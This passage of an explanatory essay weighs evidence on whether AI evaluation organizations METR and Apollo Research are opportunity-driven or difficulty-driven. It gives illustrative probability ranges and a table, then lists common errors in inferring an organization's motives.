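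The change in Apollo's research is uncertain evidence of its motives because it came at about the time Apollo raised money, which may have let it do work it had always wanted to do. Evaluation campaigns also remained central to its agenda. Other parts of Apollo clearly followed demand. It planned an office in Washington because of growing interest from the American government, and its monitoring tool, Watcher, now processes trillions of tokens a month for customers. An illustrative ratio for the change in research would be 1.1–1.6.

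The table adds these judgments to the earlier ones.

| Illustrative calculation | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Starting ratios | 51%–69% | 25%–55% |
| METR's ratios revised, linked signs counted once | 44%–57% | 32%–55% |
| Also counting what each did with new money in 2026 | 44%–61% | 35%–66% |

METR's final range falls entirely within Apollo's. Judging by their financial accounts alone, METR seemed considerably more likely than Apollo to be difficulty-driven. Revising METR's ratios and counting linked signs only once removes most of that difference, and the change in Apollo's research agenda removes most of the rest.

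### Common errors

1. Treating a rule as a motive. A rule can stay the same while the reasons for it and the cost of following it change. METR's refusal of fees, for example, was better evidence when METR was small and the money would have mattered more.

2. Counting one fact twice. This happens with sources as well as with signs. If three newspapers report that METR takes no money from developers, and all three rely on METR's own statement, a reader has one piece of evidence. The same applies to a policy and a refusal that merely follows from it.

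3. Ignoring organizations that never got funded. Suppose 20 groups propose evaluations and 20 propose alignment research, all out of conviction. Donors fund 15 of the first kind and five of the second. An outsider sees that three quarters of the surviving groups do evaluations and concludes that the founders followed the money, although none of them changed their plans. The donors' choices shaped the field, but that doesn't make any organization in it opportunity-driven.

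4. Assuming that all staff share one motive. METR employs former alignment researchers, but also an economist from OpenAI and specialists in infrastructure and operations. At Apollo, the researchers who study scheming may care about different things from the team that sells Watcher. The people who can change an organization's strategy matter most for judging its motive, and they are usually its leaders and board. Their influence still has limits, because an organization that struggles to hire can't easily pursue a plan that its researchers would leave over.
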